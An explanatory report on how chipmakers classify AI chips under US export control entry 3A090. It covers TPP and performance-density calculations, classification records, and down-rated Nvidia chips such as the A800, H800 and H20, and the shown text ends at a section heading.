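# How chipmakers deal with unclear export control classifications for down-rated and alternative AI chips

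## What US export rules ask of a chipmaker, and where the answer can be unclear

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the EAR have included numerical limits for AI chips, aimed mainly at China, and chipmakers have repeatedly designed products to stay just within them. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has twice lost the market for such products, first when BIS tightened the limits in 2023 and again in 2025, when BIS required a license for a chip that was still within them.

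Besides checking whether a chip is under the limit, a chipmaker that wants to sell abroad therefore has to work out who may receive the chip, whether BIS interprets the rule the same way, and how long those answers will remain valid.

### Who decides what a chip is

The EAR classify products using the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code called the Export Control Classification Number. According to BIS's guide *Classify your item*, the code consists of a digit for the broad category, a letter for the product group and three digits for the entry itself. Advanced AI chips belong in 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. Paragraph .a of the entry covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b covers a band of weaker ones. BIS added paragraph .c in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security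 (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), to cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain advanced AI chips.

Finding the right entry is called classification, and the chipmaker normally does it alone. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a firm may classify its product "without BIS assistance", and the exporter is responsible for getting it right. A firm that misclassifies a chip still needs any license the EAR require for it. The firm can instead ask BIS for an official classification, which BIS must provide, but the general procedure does not require this.

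Leaving classification to industry is practical because the maker knows the design and the number of products is enormous. BIS (2023), which revised the October 2022 rule, records one commenter's estimate that the rule affected tens of millions of components, software and other items. Another commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the text. BIS disagreed, though it did simplify the calculations that 3A090 required. A chipmaker's mistakes can also spread to other exporters, since BIS advises them to begin by asking the manufacturer for the classification code. A server builder or distributor that follows this advice may repeat the chipmaker's error.

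### One chip, five steps

Suppose a company in California designs an AI processor and a factory in Taiwan makes it. The chip has been on sale in the United States since 2025. Its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, is 20,000, and its memory can move 5,000 gigabytes per second. US rules still cover the chip even though it is made in Taiwan, because the EAR also apply to certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology. For advanced chips, they apply worldwide.

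The company first classifies the chip by comparing it with the thresholds in 3A090, which use TPP and performance density (TPP divided by the relevant chip area). The chip's TPP of 20,000 puts it well inside 3A090.a. If the chip had fallen outside 3A090, it would still have had a classification. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists a less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, which at its creation covered integrated circuits able to perform 8 trillion operations per second or more. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. Even an EAR99 product can need a license if BIS restricts the buyer or the intended use.

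Once a company has classified its chip, whether it needs a license to sell it depends on the destination, the recipient and the use. For most products an exporter looks up the country in a chart, but for 3A090 the EAR use lettered groups of countries. Since the 2023 revision, the license requirement has covered groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6. The most important group here is D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It has 22 members by the count in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

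A license is also required when the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the recipient is located. This "headquartered in" test has applied since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). It prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the license requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Frankfurt, for example.

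In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden users: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the seller files reports, so the same chip can be treated quite differently depending on the buyer.

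| Buyer of the imaginary chip | License required? | Published review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese cloud company in Shenzhen | Yes | Case by case if the exporter meets set conditions; otherwise presumption of denial |
| Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese parent | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Malaysian-owned cloud company in Kuala Lumpur | Yes, since November 2026 | Case by case |
| Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a US company | No, if the seller reports monthly | Does not arise |
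| German-owned company in Frankfurt | No | Does not arise |

The two "no" answers also depend on how the chips will be used. Another part of the November 2026 rule requires a license for a sale anywhere in the world if the seller knows the chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Six hundred of the imaginary chips come to exactly 12 million, so the sale needs a license if the seller knows the German company plans to rent 601 of them to a customer in Shenzhen. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that there is no general exemption for data centers that US companies run.

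If the EAR require a license, the company next looks for a license exception, a standing permission to ship without one. The October 2022 rule left very few of these for advanced chips, such as those for replacement parts and some government uses. In 2023 BIS created another, Notified Advanced Computing, under which a firm notifies BIS before a planned shipment instead of applying for a license. It covers some weaker chips and some chips for uses other than data centers. The imaginary chip does not qualify because it is a powerful data center chip. A chip that does qualify may still lose the exception because of its use, since the new data center control allows no exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

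The remaining option is to apply for a license, and BIS reviews applications under a published policy. A presumption of denial means the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review means BIS and other agencies will weigh the particular sale. Until January 2026, the Shenzhen sale would have faced a presumption of denial. It can now get case-by-case review, because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows this for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as long as they ship from the United States and not directly from the factory in Taiwan. A sale to the Frankfurt subsidiary still faces the stricter presumption of denial, because the change covered only end users located in China or Macau. The revision did not change the chip's classification or the requirement to get a license.

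The license decision comes last, and a more favorable review policy does not guarantee a sale. In August 2026, seven months after the policy change, NVIDIA forecast quarterly revenue of about $108 billion and assumed that none of it would come from data center computing products in China. The forecast alone does not show how much of this was due to licenses and how much to buyers.

### Down-rated and alternative products

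A company that wants to avoid these odds can try to offer a product that 3A090 doesn't cover. It might sell a down-rated product, which is a version of an existing chip with some capability reduced so that it falls outside a control. The best-known example is Nvidia's H20, which Fortune (2025) described as the company's latest attempt at a processor for China that complied with US law. A company might instead sell an alternative product, which is a different chip or architecture offered in place of the controlled one, such as a workstation graphics card or a processor specialized for running trained AI models.

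The terms "down-rated" and "alternative" have no legal standing. BIS applies the same list to both kinds of chip, and a chip's classification doesn't depend on whether it is weaker than its predecessor or has a controlled chip in its family. For a down-rated chip, the company can compare it with the original to work out how much its performance was reduced and whether that is enough. It may be harder to tell how BIS's measures apply to an alternative chip, because the design may do arithmetic, or divide work between components, in a way the people who wrote the thresholds did not have in mind.

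### Four kinds of uncertainty

When a chipmaker calls a product's export status unclear, it can mean any of four things.

A chipmaker may not know how the rule applies to its chip. For example, part of 3A090 depends on whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers. The maker of a workstation graphics card may be unsure whether the card fits that description if customers keep installing it in servers.

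The regulator may read the rule differently than companies do. In November 2026, BIS asserted that its 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China had always covered some companies that only rented the chips remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicted that this position would surprise many firms.

The rule may change. Nvidia built the A800 and H800 to comply with the October 2022 limits, and a year later BIS replaced those limits with new ones that covered both chips.

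A chipmaker may also not get a license, or may get it too late to plan around. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD, its main US rival, could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia still left the H20 out of its forecast, and that the government had not published a regulation to put the deal into effect.

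It helps to keep these uncertainties apart because they are resolved in different ways. Careful measurement can remove much of the doubt about a chip's numbers. A firm can ask BIS how it reads a provision, though that reading may change. BIS advised in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the November 2026 rule "materially narrows" that position. Neither measuring a chip nor asking BIS can tell a firm what the thresholds will be in two years. A firm learns whether it will get a license only by applying, usually after it has paid for the design.

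The H20 shows how easily the four are confused. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a license to sell the chip to China. The government had added this requirement by letter, and neither the chip nor the published thresholds had changed. Many people wrongly took the disclosure to mean that the H20 had turned out to be over the limit.

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 7, 2022: first advanced computing rule, which created 3A090. Nvidia's A100 and H100.
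- October 17, 2023: revised advanced computing rule, effective November 17. Nvidia's A800 and H800.
- December 2, 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). High-bandwidth memory.
- January 15, 2025: AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. All chips in 3A090.a.
- January 16, 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Advanced logic chips from fabricators and packagers.
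- April 2025: license requirements by letter. Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.
- May 13, 2025: announcement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. All chips in 3A090.a.
- January 15, 2026: revised license review policy. Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips.
- May 31, 2026: guidance on the "headquartered in" test. All chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b.
- November 19, 2026: remote access rule. All chips in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory.

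The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. For the eighteen months before that, the Diffusion Rule had remained in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce it, and companies had to judge for themselves which parts still applied. One unclear part was the "headquartered in" test. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of this older requirement from one section of the EAR to another, so when BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, firms began to ask whether the old requirement still applied, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. BIS did not confirm in writing that it did until May 31, 2026. The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement, the ranking of countries into tiers and a control on the trained parameters of AI models. BIS kept one of the Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced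 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

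## Calculating whether a chip crosses the thresholds

Whether 3A090 covers an AI chip depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. For chips with a TPP under 4,800, it also depends on whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centers. An engineer with the datasheet and the size of the silicon can calculate both numbers in a few minutes, but some inputs are easy to misread, and one common mistake doubles the result.

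The maker's name for a chip doesn't affect whether 3A090 covers it. BIS lists graphics processors, tensor processing units, vision processors, programmable logic and custom single-purpose chips among the products the entry can cover.

### Total processing performance

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The basic step is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. BIS counts how many trillion of these steps a chip could do each second at its theoretical peak, and calls the result MacTOPS. The formula is:

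TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, which is why BIS includes the 2. In practice, multiplying a datasheet's figure in TOPS or teraFLOPS (both mean trillions of operations per second) by the bit length gives the TPP. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

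A designer who has no datasheet yet can calculate a chip's peak performance from its hardware. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that each of Nvidia's first Tensor Cores, units specialized for multiplying grids of numbers, did 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, had 640 of these cores and ran at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 62.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so this is about 125 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of about 2,000 at 16 bits. Real programs run slower because processors spend time waiting for data, but BIS asks for the theoretical maximum, so low benchmark results don't reduce a chip's TPP.

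The bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits, the bit length is 8. If it multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit number, the bit length is 16.

Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and the maker has to use whichever gives the highest TPP. At 64 bits, Nvidia rates its H100 at 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288. At 16 bits, the chip does about 989 trillion, for a TPP of more than 15,800. If makers could choose the bit length, Nvidia could have presented the H100 as falling below the 4,800 threshold.

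A firm can calculate double the correct TPP if it overlooks sparsity. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some of the work when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. This doubles the peak rate, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled figure. BIS uses the rate for dense data, with no skipping, so a firm has to halve the doubled figure before calculating TPP. A firm that forgets won't break the law, but it may give up a market it could have served.

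BIS also assumes that the peak rate is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure" (presumably a misprint for "manual or brochure"). This helps distributors, who rarely know more than the brochure contains. But a chipmaker that advertises a lower rate than its hardware could reach may not be able to rely on the brochure, because BIS also requires the maximum "theoretically possible". The cautious approach is to work out both rates and use the higher one.

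### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. BIS counts the whole area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Leading factories adopted these transistors around the 16-nanometer generation.

Memory dies don't count toward the area used to calculate performance density, and neither do logic dies with older, flat transistors. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. If a die does count, BIS includes its whole area, even the parts that do no AI arithmetic or that the maker has switched off. Disabling half the cores on a die therefore halves both its TPP and its performance density, because the area stays the same.

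If the rules limited only TPP, a firm could split a powerful design into several small chips, each under the limit, and sell a customer any number of them. The density tests make this harder by applying a lower TPP limit to small chips that pack a lot of computing into their area.

### The tests in 3A090

Under 3A090.a, BIS controls chips with:

- a TPP of at least 4,800; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

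Under 3A090.b, it controls chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

The minimum die size that keeps a data center chip outside both paragraphs shows more clearly what these tests permit.

| TPP of the data center chip | Density must be | Die area must be |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Anything | Anything |
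| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | More than 500 mm² at the bottom of the range, about 750 mm² at the top |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | More than 1,500 mm² at the bottom of the range, about 3,000 mm² at the top |
| 4,800 or more | No density is low enough | No area is large enough |

The machines that print advanced chips can expose only about 858 square millimeters at a time, which sets a practical limit on die size. A die that large with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, well above the 1.6 threshold. For a data center chip with one modern die, the practical TPP limit is therefore 2,400 rather than the better-known 4,800. Getting close to 2,400 takes a die of nearly 750 square millimeters, which is expensive to make. A large, slow chip is therefore more likely to stay under the thresholds than a small, efficient one. Nvidia's L4, a small server card, has only about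 an eighth of the H100's TPP, but its die is just 294 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.6 and it falls under 3A090.a, as the H100 does.

The remaining paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its area, regardless of TPP. BIS excludes memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so an AI chip doesn't fall under 3A090.c just because it contains this memory.

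BIS introduced the present tests in October 2023, after working with its technical advisory committees, and reprinted them in full in February 2025. Later amendments appear not to have changed them. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only a date in a note to the 3A090 entry. BIS (2026) used the existing definition of TPP when it revised its license review policy in January. The November 2026 rule amended the control list, but BIS mentioned no change to the thresholds in its summary, and neither Morrison Foerster nor Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes one among the rule's main changes. BIS changed other parts of the system, including two license exceptions mentioned in the 2025 version of 3A090, so an old copy of the entry is no longer reliable on every point.

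Chips have become faster while the thresholds have stayed the same. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a product line with a TPP of 1,200 would reach 2,400 in under a year and a half.

### Three chips

The calculations below use Nvidia's ratings for the server-module version of the H100, the H20, and the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card it introduced for China in 2025.

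| Chip | Dense operations per second | TPP | Die area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion at 16 bits | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 trillion at 16 bits | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 trillion at 4 bits | 4,750 | 750 mm² | 6.3 | Outside 3A090 if not designed or marketed for data centers |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so no plausible error in the inputs could bring it under the limit. As a rough check, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

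The H20, which Nvidia made by limiting a more powerful design, is much closer to the thresholds. Its TPP is less than half of 4,800. Because its TPP exceeds 1,600, a density of 5.92 would put it under 3A090.a, but that would require the same performance from a die of 400 square millimeters or less. The chip narrowly misses 3A090.b in two ways, since its TPP is 32 short of 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is a little below 3.2.

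The H20 would have been controlled under 3A090.b if it had about 1.4% more throughput, or the same throughput on a die of 740 square millimeters or less, about 9% smaller than the real one. The die's area is fixed once it is manufactured, but throughput rises with clock speed, so a firmware update that raised the H20's peak clock by 1.4% would turn it into a controlled chip.

The H20 also shows that it can be unclear which processing units count toward a chip's TPP. BIS instructs firms to add up the TPP of all of them, but the figure of 2,368 includes only the H20's Tensor Cores and leaves out its ordinary cores, which can also do multiply-accumulates. Those cores are rated at 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, so counting them would add 1,408 and bring the total to 3,776, well inside 3A090.b. BIS doesn't seem to count this way. If it did, Nvidia would already have needed a license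 to sell the H20 to China, and the government would have had no reason to impose a license requirement by letter in April 2025. That is only an inference, and a firm whose chip combines processing units in an unusual way shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 D. This is a 4-bit rate that assumes sparsity, so the dense rate is half as high and the TPP is 4,750, about 1% below the limit of 4,800. Someone who missed the sparsity assumption would get 9,500 and conclude that the card was far over the limit. Nvidia would also need to check the card's other bit lengths, since the highest TPP counts and even a slightly higher one could reach the limit.

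The card's density of 6.3 is above 5.92, so if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centers, it would fall under 3A090.a along with the H100. The standard RTX 5090, which Nvidia advertises at 3,352 trillion operations per second on the same basis, has a TPP of about 6,700, so it falls under 3A090.a even though it is also a gaming card.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centers

BIS treats the two gaming cards differently because of a note that excludes a chip from 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a whatever its intended market, but the Notified Advanced Computing license exception is available for it only if it is not for data centers.

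The exclusion also covers products that contain the chip. A desktop computer with an excluded graphics card doesn't become a controlled computer because of the card.

Because BIS wrote "designed or marketed", either one is enough to lose the exclusion. A chip designed for servers doesn't qualify even if its advertising mentions only workstations, and a chip designed for gamers can lose the exclusion if the maker starts pitching it to cloud companies. The test doesn't cover how customers use the chip. If they install gaming cards in server racks without the maker's encouragement, that alone shouldn't change the classification, though it will make people ask what the maker intended.

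Some cases remain unclear. The entry doesn't define a data center, and the space for related definitions reads "N/A". The entry also doesn't specify whose marketing counts. Nvidia, for example, sells many of its gaming chips to other companies that build and advertise the finished cards, and one of those companies might promote a card for servers without Nvidia's approval. It is also unclear whether advertising a card for "AI development" counts as marketing it for data centers, since a developer may use a desktop computer or rent servers in a data center.

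BIS doesn't specify in the entry what evidence a firm should keep, so the firm has to rely on ordinary business records. Early documents that set out who the product was for and what it had to do are probably the most useful evidence of its design. The hardware is also evidence, since a card with its own fans and display outputs looks like a desktop product, while one that depends on a server's airflow and has fast links to other cards looks like a data center product. To show how it marketed the product, the firm can keep dated copies of web pages, brochures and sales presentations, and its instructions to distributors. License terms may also help. Nvidia's license for its GeForce gaming drivers has long prohibited most data center use. Nvidia had commercial reasons for this, but the term still supports the view that it doesn't offer the cards for data centers.

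The file should also include evidence against the firm's conclusion, such as a server product built on the same die, and explain why the firm still reached it. Gaming advertisements will be weak evidence if BIS later finds an email in which a sales manager offers the card to a cloud company. The evidence about design is mostly complete when the product goes on sale, but marketing continues, so the firm has to keep checking its marketing for as long as it sells the chip.

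### Putting together the classification file

The marketing evidence is part of a larger file where the firm records how it classified the chip. Much of the rest comes from people who don't normally deal with export rules, and it helps to note what kind of information each person provides.

| Input | Who supplies it | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processing units and multiply-accumulates per cycle | Chip architects | Counted from the design |
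| Maximum clock speed | Product engineers | Rated: the firm sets the limit |
| Advertised operations per second | Datasheet or marketing team | Rated |
| Die area | Layout team or factory | Measured |
| Type of transistor | Factory | Known from the manufacturing process |
| Which processing units to add together | Engineers and export lawyers | Judged |
| Whether the chip is for data centers | Product managers, marketing team and export lawyers | Judged |

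Anyone with the chip can repeat a measurement to check it, but a rated input is partly the firm's own choice, so the firm should document what prevents the chip from running faster than its rating. The firm should also record the reasons for its judgments when it makes them, because it may have to defend them to BIS years later.

A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Identify the exact product by part number, die version, firmware and clock limit, and save a copy of the current text of 3A090. Two products with the same die can have different classifications.
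2. Calculate the peak dense rate at every bit length the chip supports, and compare the results with all the rates the firm has published. Where they differ, use the higher figure and find out why.
3. Calculate TPP at each bit length and take the highest. Divide it by the applicable die area to get the density.
4. Compare the results with each test in 3A090 without rounding them first. A TPP of 2,399.6 is outside a test that begins at 2,400, but a datasheet that rounds to the nearest whole number can make it look as if it is inside, or hide a chip that really is.
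5. If the answer depends on whether the chip is for data centers, have a named person decide and sign the explanation.
6. Record how far the chip is from the nearest threshold, and list the events that would require a new calculation, such as a firmware update, a faster version, a new sales campaign or an amendment to 3A090.

The firm then has to keep the file, generally for five years under the EAR. A distributor or server builder can repeat the TPP calculation from a public datasheet, but datasheets often omit the die area, so it may need to ask the chipmaker for the performance density.

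The factory needs the results too. Since 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers, unless they can show otherwise by a method BIS accepts. One method is to get a datasheet or signed statement of the chip's TPP and density from its designer, but BIS must recognize the designer as "approved" or "authorized". In the 2025 version of the entry, BIS also allowed certain factories and packaging companies to rely on the transistor count, generally if the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion. They couldn't do this for the H20, because its die is the same size as the H100's and has about 80 billion transistors. For a chip of this kind, the factory therefore depends on the designer's figures.

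In November 2026 BIS reduced these options for designers in some countries. Designers headquartered anywhere other than Taiwan or two groups of friendly countries already couldn't be "authorized" under the 2025 version, and according to Holland & Knight, those without BIS's approval will now face immediate disruption. The firm gives Israel as an important example. For other designers, BIS's April extension set December 31, 2026 as the deadline to apply for approval, after which applicants can remain authorized for 180 days. The presumption applies only to fabricators and packagers, so it doesn't change the designer's own classification. But an Israeli company without BIS's approval could correctly calculate that its chip is outside 3A090, and the factory that makes it could still need a license to ship it.

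## Ways to down-rate a chip, and what the rules did next

A company whose chip falls inside 3A090 can change the design until it falls outside. The smallest sufficient change depends on what BIS measures. In 2022 BIS measured how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed those links and kept the chip's AI arithmetic performance the same. In October 2023 BIS switched to limits based only on arithmetic performance, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much lower arithmetic performance than the H100 but equally fast links.

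### Slower links

Under the October 2022 version of 3A090 (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022), BIS controlled a chip only if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800, measured by an early version of TPP, and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a performance of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second.

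Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's computing speed but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that, according to Nvidia, the chip went into production in the third quarter. Production therefore began before BIS published the rule on October 7 or, if Nvidia meant its fiscal quarter, at most a few weeks after. Nvidia already knew roughly where the limits would be, because the government had restricted the A100 by letter in August. The company declined to tell Lee whether it had consulted the Commerce Department.

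HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia had left such a large gap below 600 gigabytes per second so that it could sell a 500-gigabyte-per-second version later. Part of the gap exists because BIS counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs, and the A800's ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds 64 gigabytes per second, for a total of 464. But a 500-gigabyte-per-second version would still have fit under the limit, at 564.

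On paper, Nvidia could also have escaped the controls by cutting the A100's arithmetic performance by 4%, but the 2022 text made that riskier. BIS then defined bit length as the longest of any input or output, whereas it now looks only at the inputs. The A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and produce a 32-bit result, so on a strict reading its score was 9,984, twice what Nvidia's datasheet implied. The link speed limit was less ambiguous. Cutting link speed also worked for the much more powerful H100, which Nvidia turned into the H800 by reducing the links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

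Slow links matter most when many chips work on one model. Tensor parallelism, one way of dividing up the work, needs a lot of traffic because several chips share each multiplication and have to exchange results at every layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the links made it inefficient, gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards, and designed the model so that each piece of text needed data from at most four servers.

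According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. The software that moved the data occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks. Some of this overhead would exist without export controls, since H100s in a large cluster also spend time exchanging data. DeepSeek's approach suggests that a skilled team could offset much of the H800's disadvantage with engineering.

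The effect on inference (running a model after training) depends on the model's size. A model that fits on one chip runs as fast on an A800 as on an A100, but the connections between chips can limit the speed of a large model spread over many chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek's model could theoretically produce at most 67 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user if the chips communicated over network cards at 50 gigabytes per second, and at most about 1,200 over links at 900 gigabytes per second.

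### Reduced 64-bit arithmetic

Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, from the H100's 67 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion. This barely affects AI customers, who train and run models on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, but it is a much greater loss for scientists who simulate weather or nuclear reactions. Nvidia has since given 64-bit arithmetic a low priority even in chips it doesn't down-rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best data center chip of 2025 had almost 63 times the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's.

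Zhao and colleagues attribute the H800's cut in 64-bit performance to "regulatory compliance", but it made no difference under 3A090, because the chip scores higher at 16 bits. The cut probably had more to do with other controls, such as 4A003, an older entry that covers whole computers and is based on 64-bit arithmetic. A commenter quoted by BIS in 2023 put the 4A003 limit at 29 weighted teraFLOPS, soon to rise to 70. A server with eight H100s is well over both figures, while one with eight H800s, at about 8 teraFLOPS before weighting, is under both. A chipmaker that looks only at 3A090 can miss limits that apply to the products its customers build.

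### Why BIS stopped measuring links

In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from 3A090, explaining that certain chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. BIS did not name the A800 or H800 in that passage, but CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed. After the change, a TPP of 4,800 was enough for a chip to be controlled, and the A800 and H800 both exceeded that.

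DeepSeek's later success with the H800 supports BIS's judgment about training. The 2022 test also set no limit on arithmetic performance as long as a chip's links were slow. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, the most powerful chip in their data, had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could export under the 2022 test and 23.6 times that of the best chip it could export under the later test.

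BIS added a performance density threshold because, it wrote, a buyer could get around a limit on processing performance alone by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combining them. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS described the threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

BIS also decided that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use some weaker chips to train large AI systems. It put these chips in 3A090.b and allowed sales to China under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which gives the government 25 days to decide whether a sale can proceed without a license.

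Anyone who read only BIS's replies to comments could have learned the wrong test. When a commenter asked how to calculate link speed, BIS answered that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. But the revised entry does not include link speed, and BIS announced in the press release that it had removed the parameter. A firm has to classify its chip by the entry itself, and this contradiction is a good reason to check BIS's explanations against the text.

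The new rule was due to take effect on November 17, 2023. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the license requirement already applied to its data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The A800 had been on the market for about a year and the H800 for less.

### Fewer active cores and lower clocks

Because the test no longer included link speed, Nvidia had to reduce its chips' arithmetic performance. A chipmaker can do this by switching off some of a chip's cores, running the cores at a lower clock speed, or limiting how much work each core does per cycle. Nvidia designed three data center chips for China this way, and each fell just under a different limit. The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's ratings.

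| Original and Chinese version | TPP before | TPP after | Density after | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H20 | 15,824 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L40, L20 | 2,896 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L4, L2 | 1,940 | 1,544 | 5.3 | TPP of 1,600 |

The L20 has a TPP above 1,600, so its performance density has to stay below 3.2 to avoid 3A090.b. Its die is about 609 square millimeters, which allows a TPP of up to about 1,948, only 2% more than Nvidia's rating. The L2 has a much smaller die, and its performance density would put it in 3A090.b if its TPP reached 1,600. Nvidia kept the L2's TPP 3.5% below that threshold.

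All three chips were outside 3A090 when Nvidia introduced them, and Del Sozzo and colleagues list them as the best chips Nvidia could export under the thresholds. After the government's letter of April 2025, Nvidia could no longer export the H20 freely.

Cutting a chip's arithmetic speed directly slows training. If the arithmetic units are the bottleneck, an H20 takes 6.7 times as long as an H100 on the same work. A customer can buy more H20s to make up the difference, but needs more electricity, space and networking to run them. The L20 has about a third less arithmetic speed than the L40, and the L2 about a fifth less than the L4, but both keep the original chip's memory.

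Nvidia slowed some parts of the H20 more than others. Its ordinary cores do about a third less 32-bit arithmetic than the H100's, but its Tensor Cores are 85% slower. A chipmaker can also leave out a whole die, as in Nvidia's proposed B30A, which would have one die where the B300 has two. But half of a B300 is still far over the thresholds, so the B30A would need a license.

### Why the H20 is good at inference

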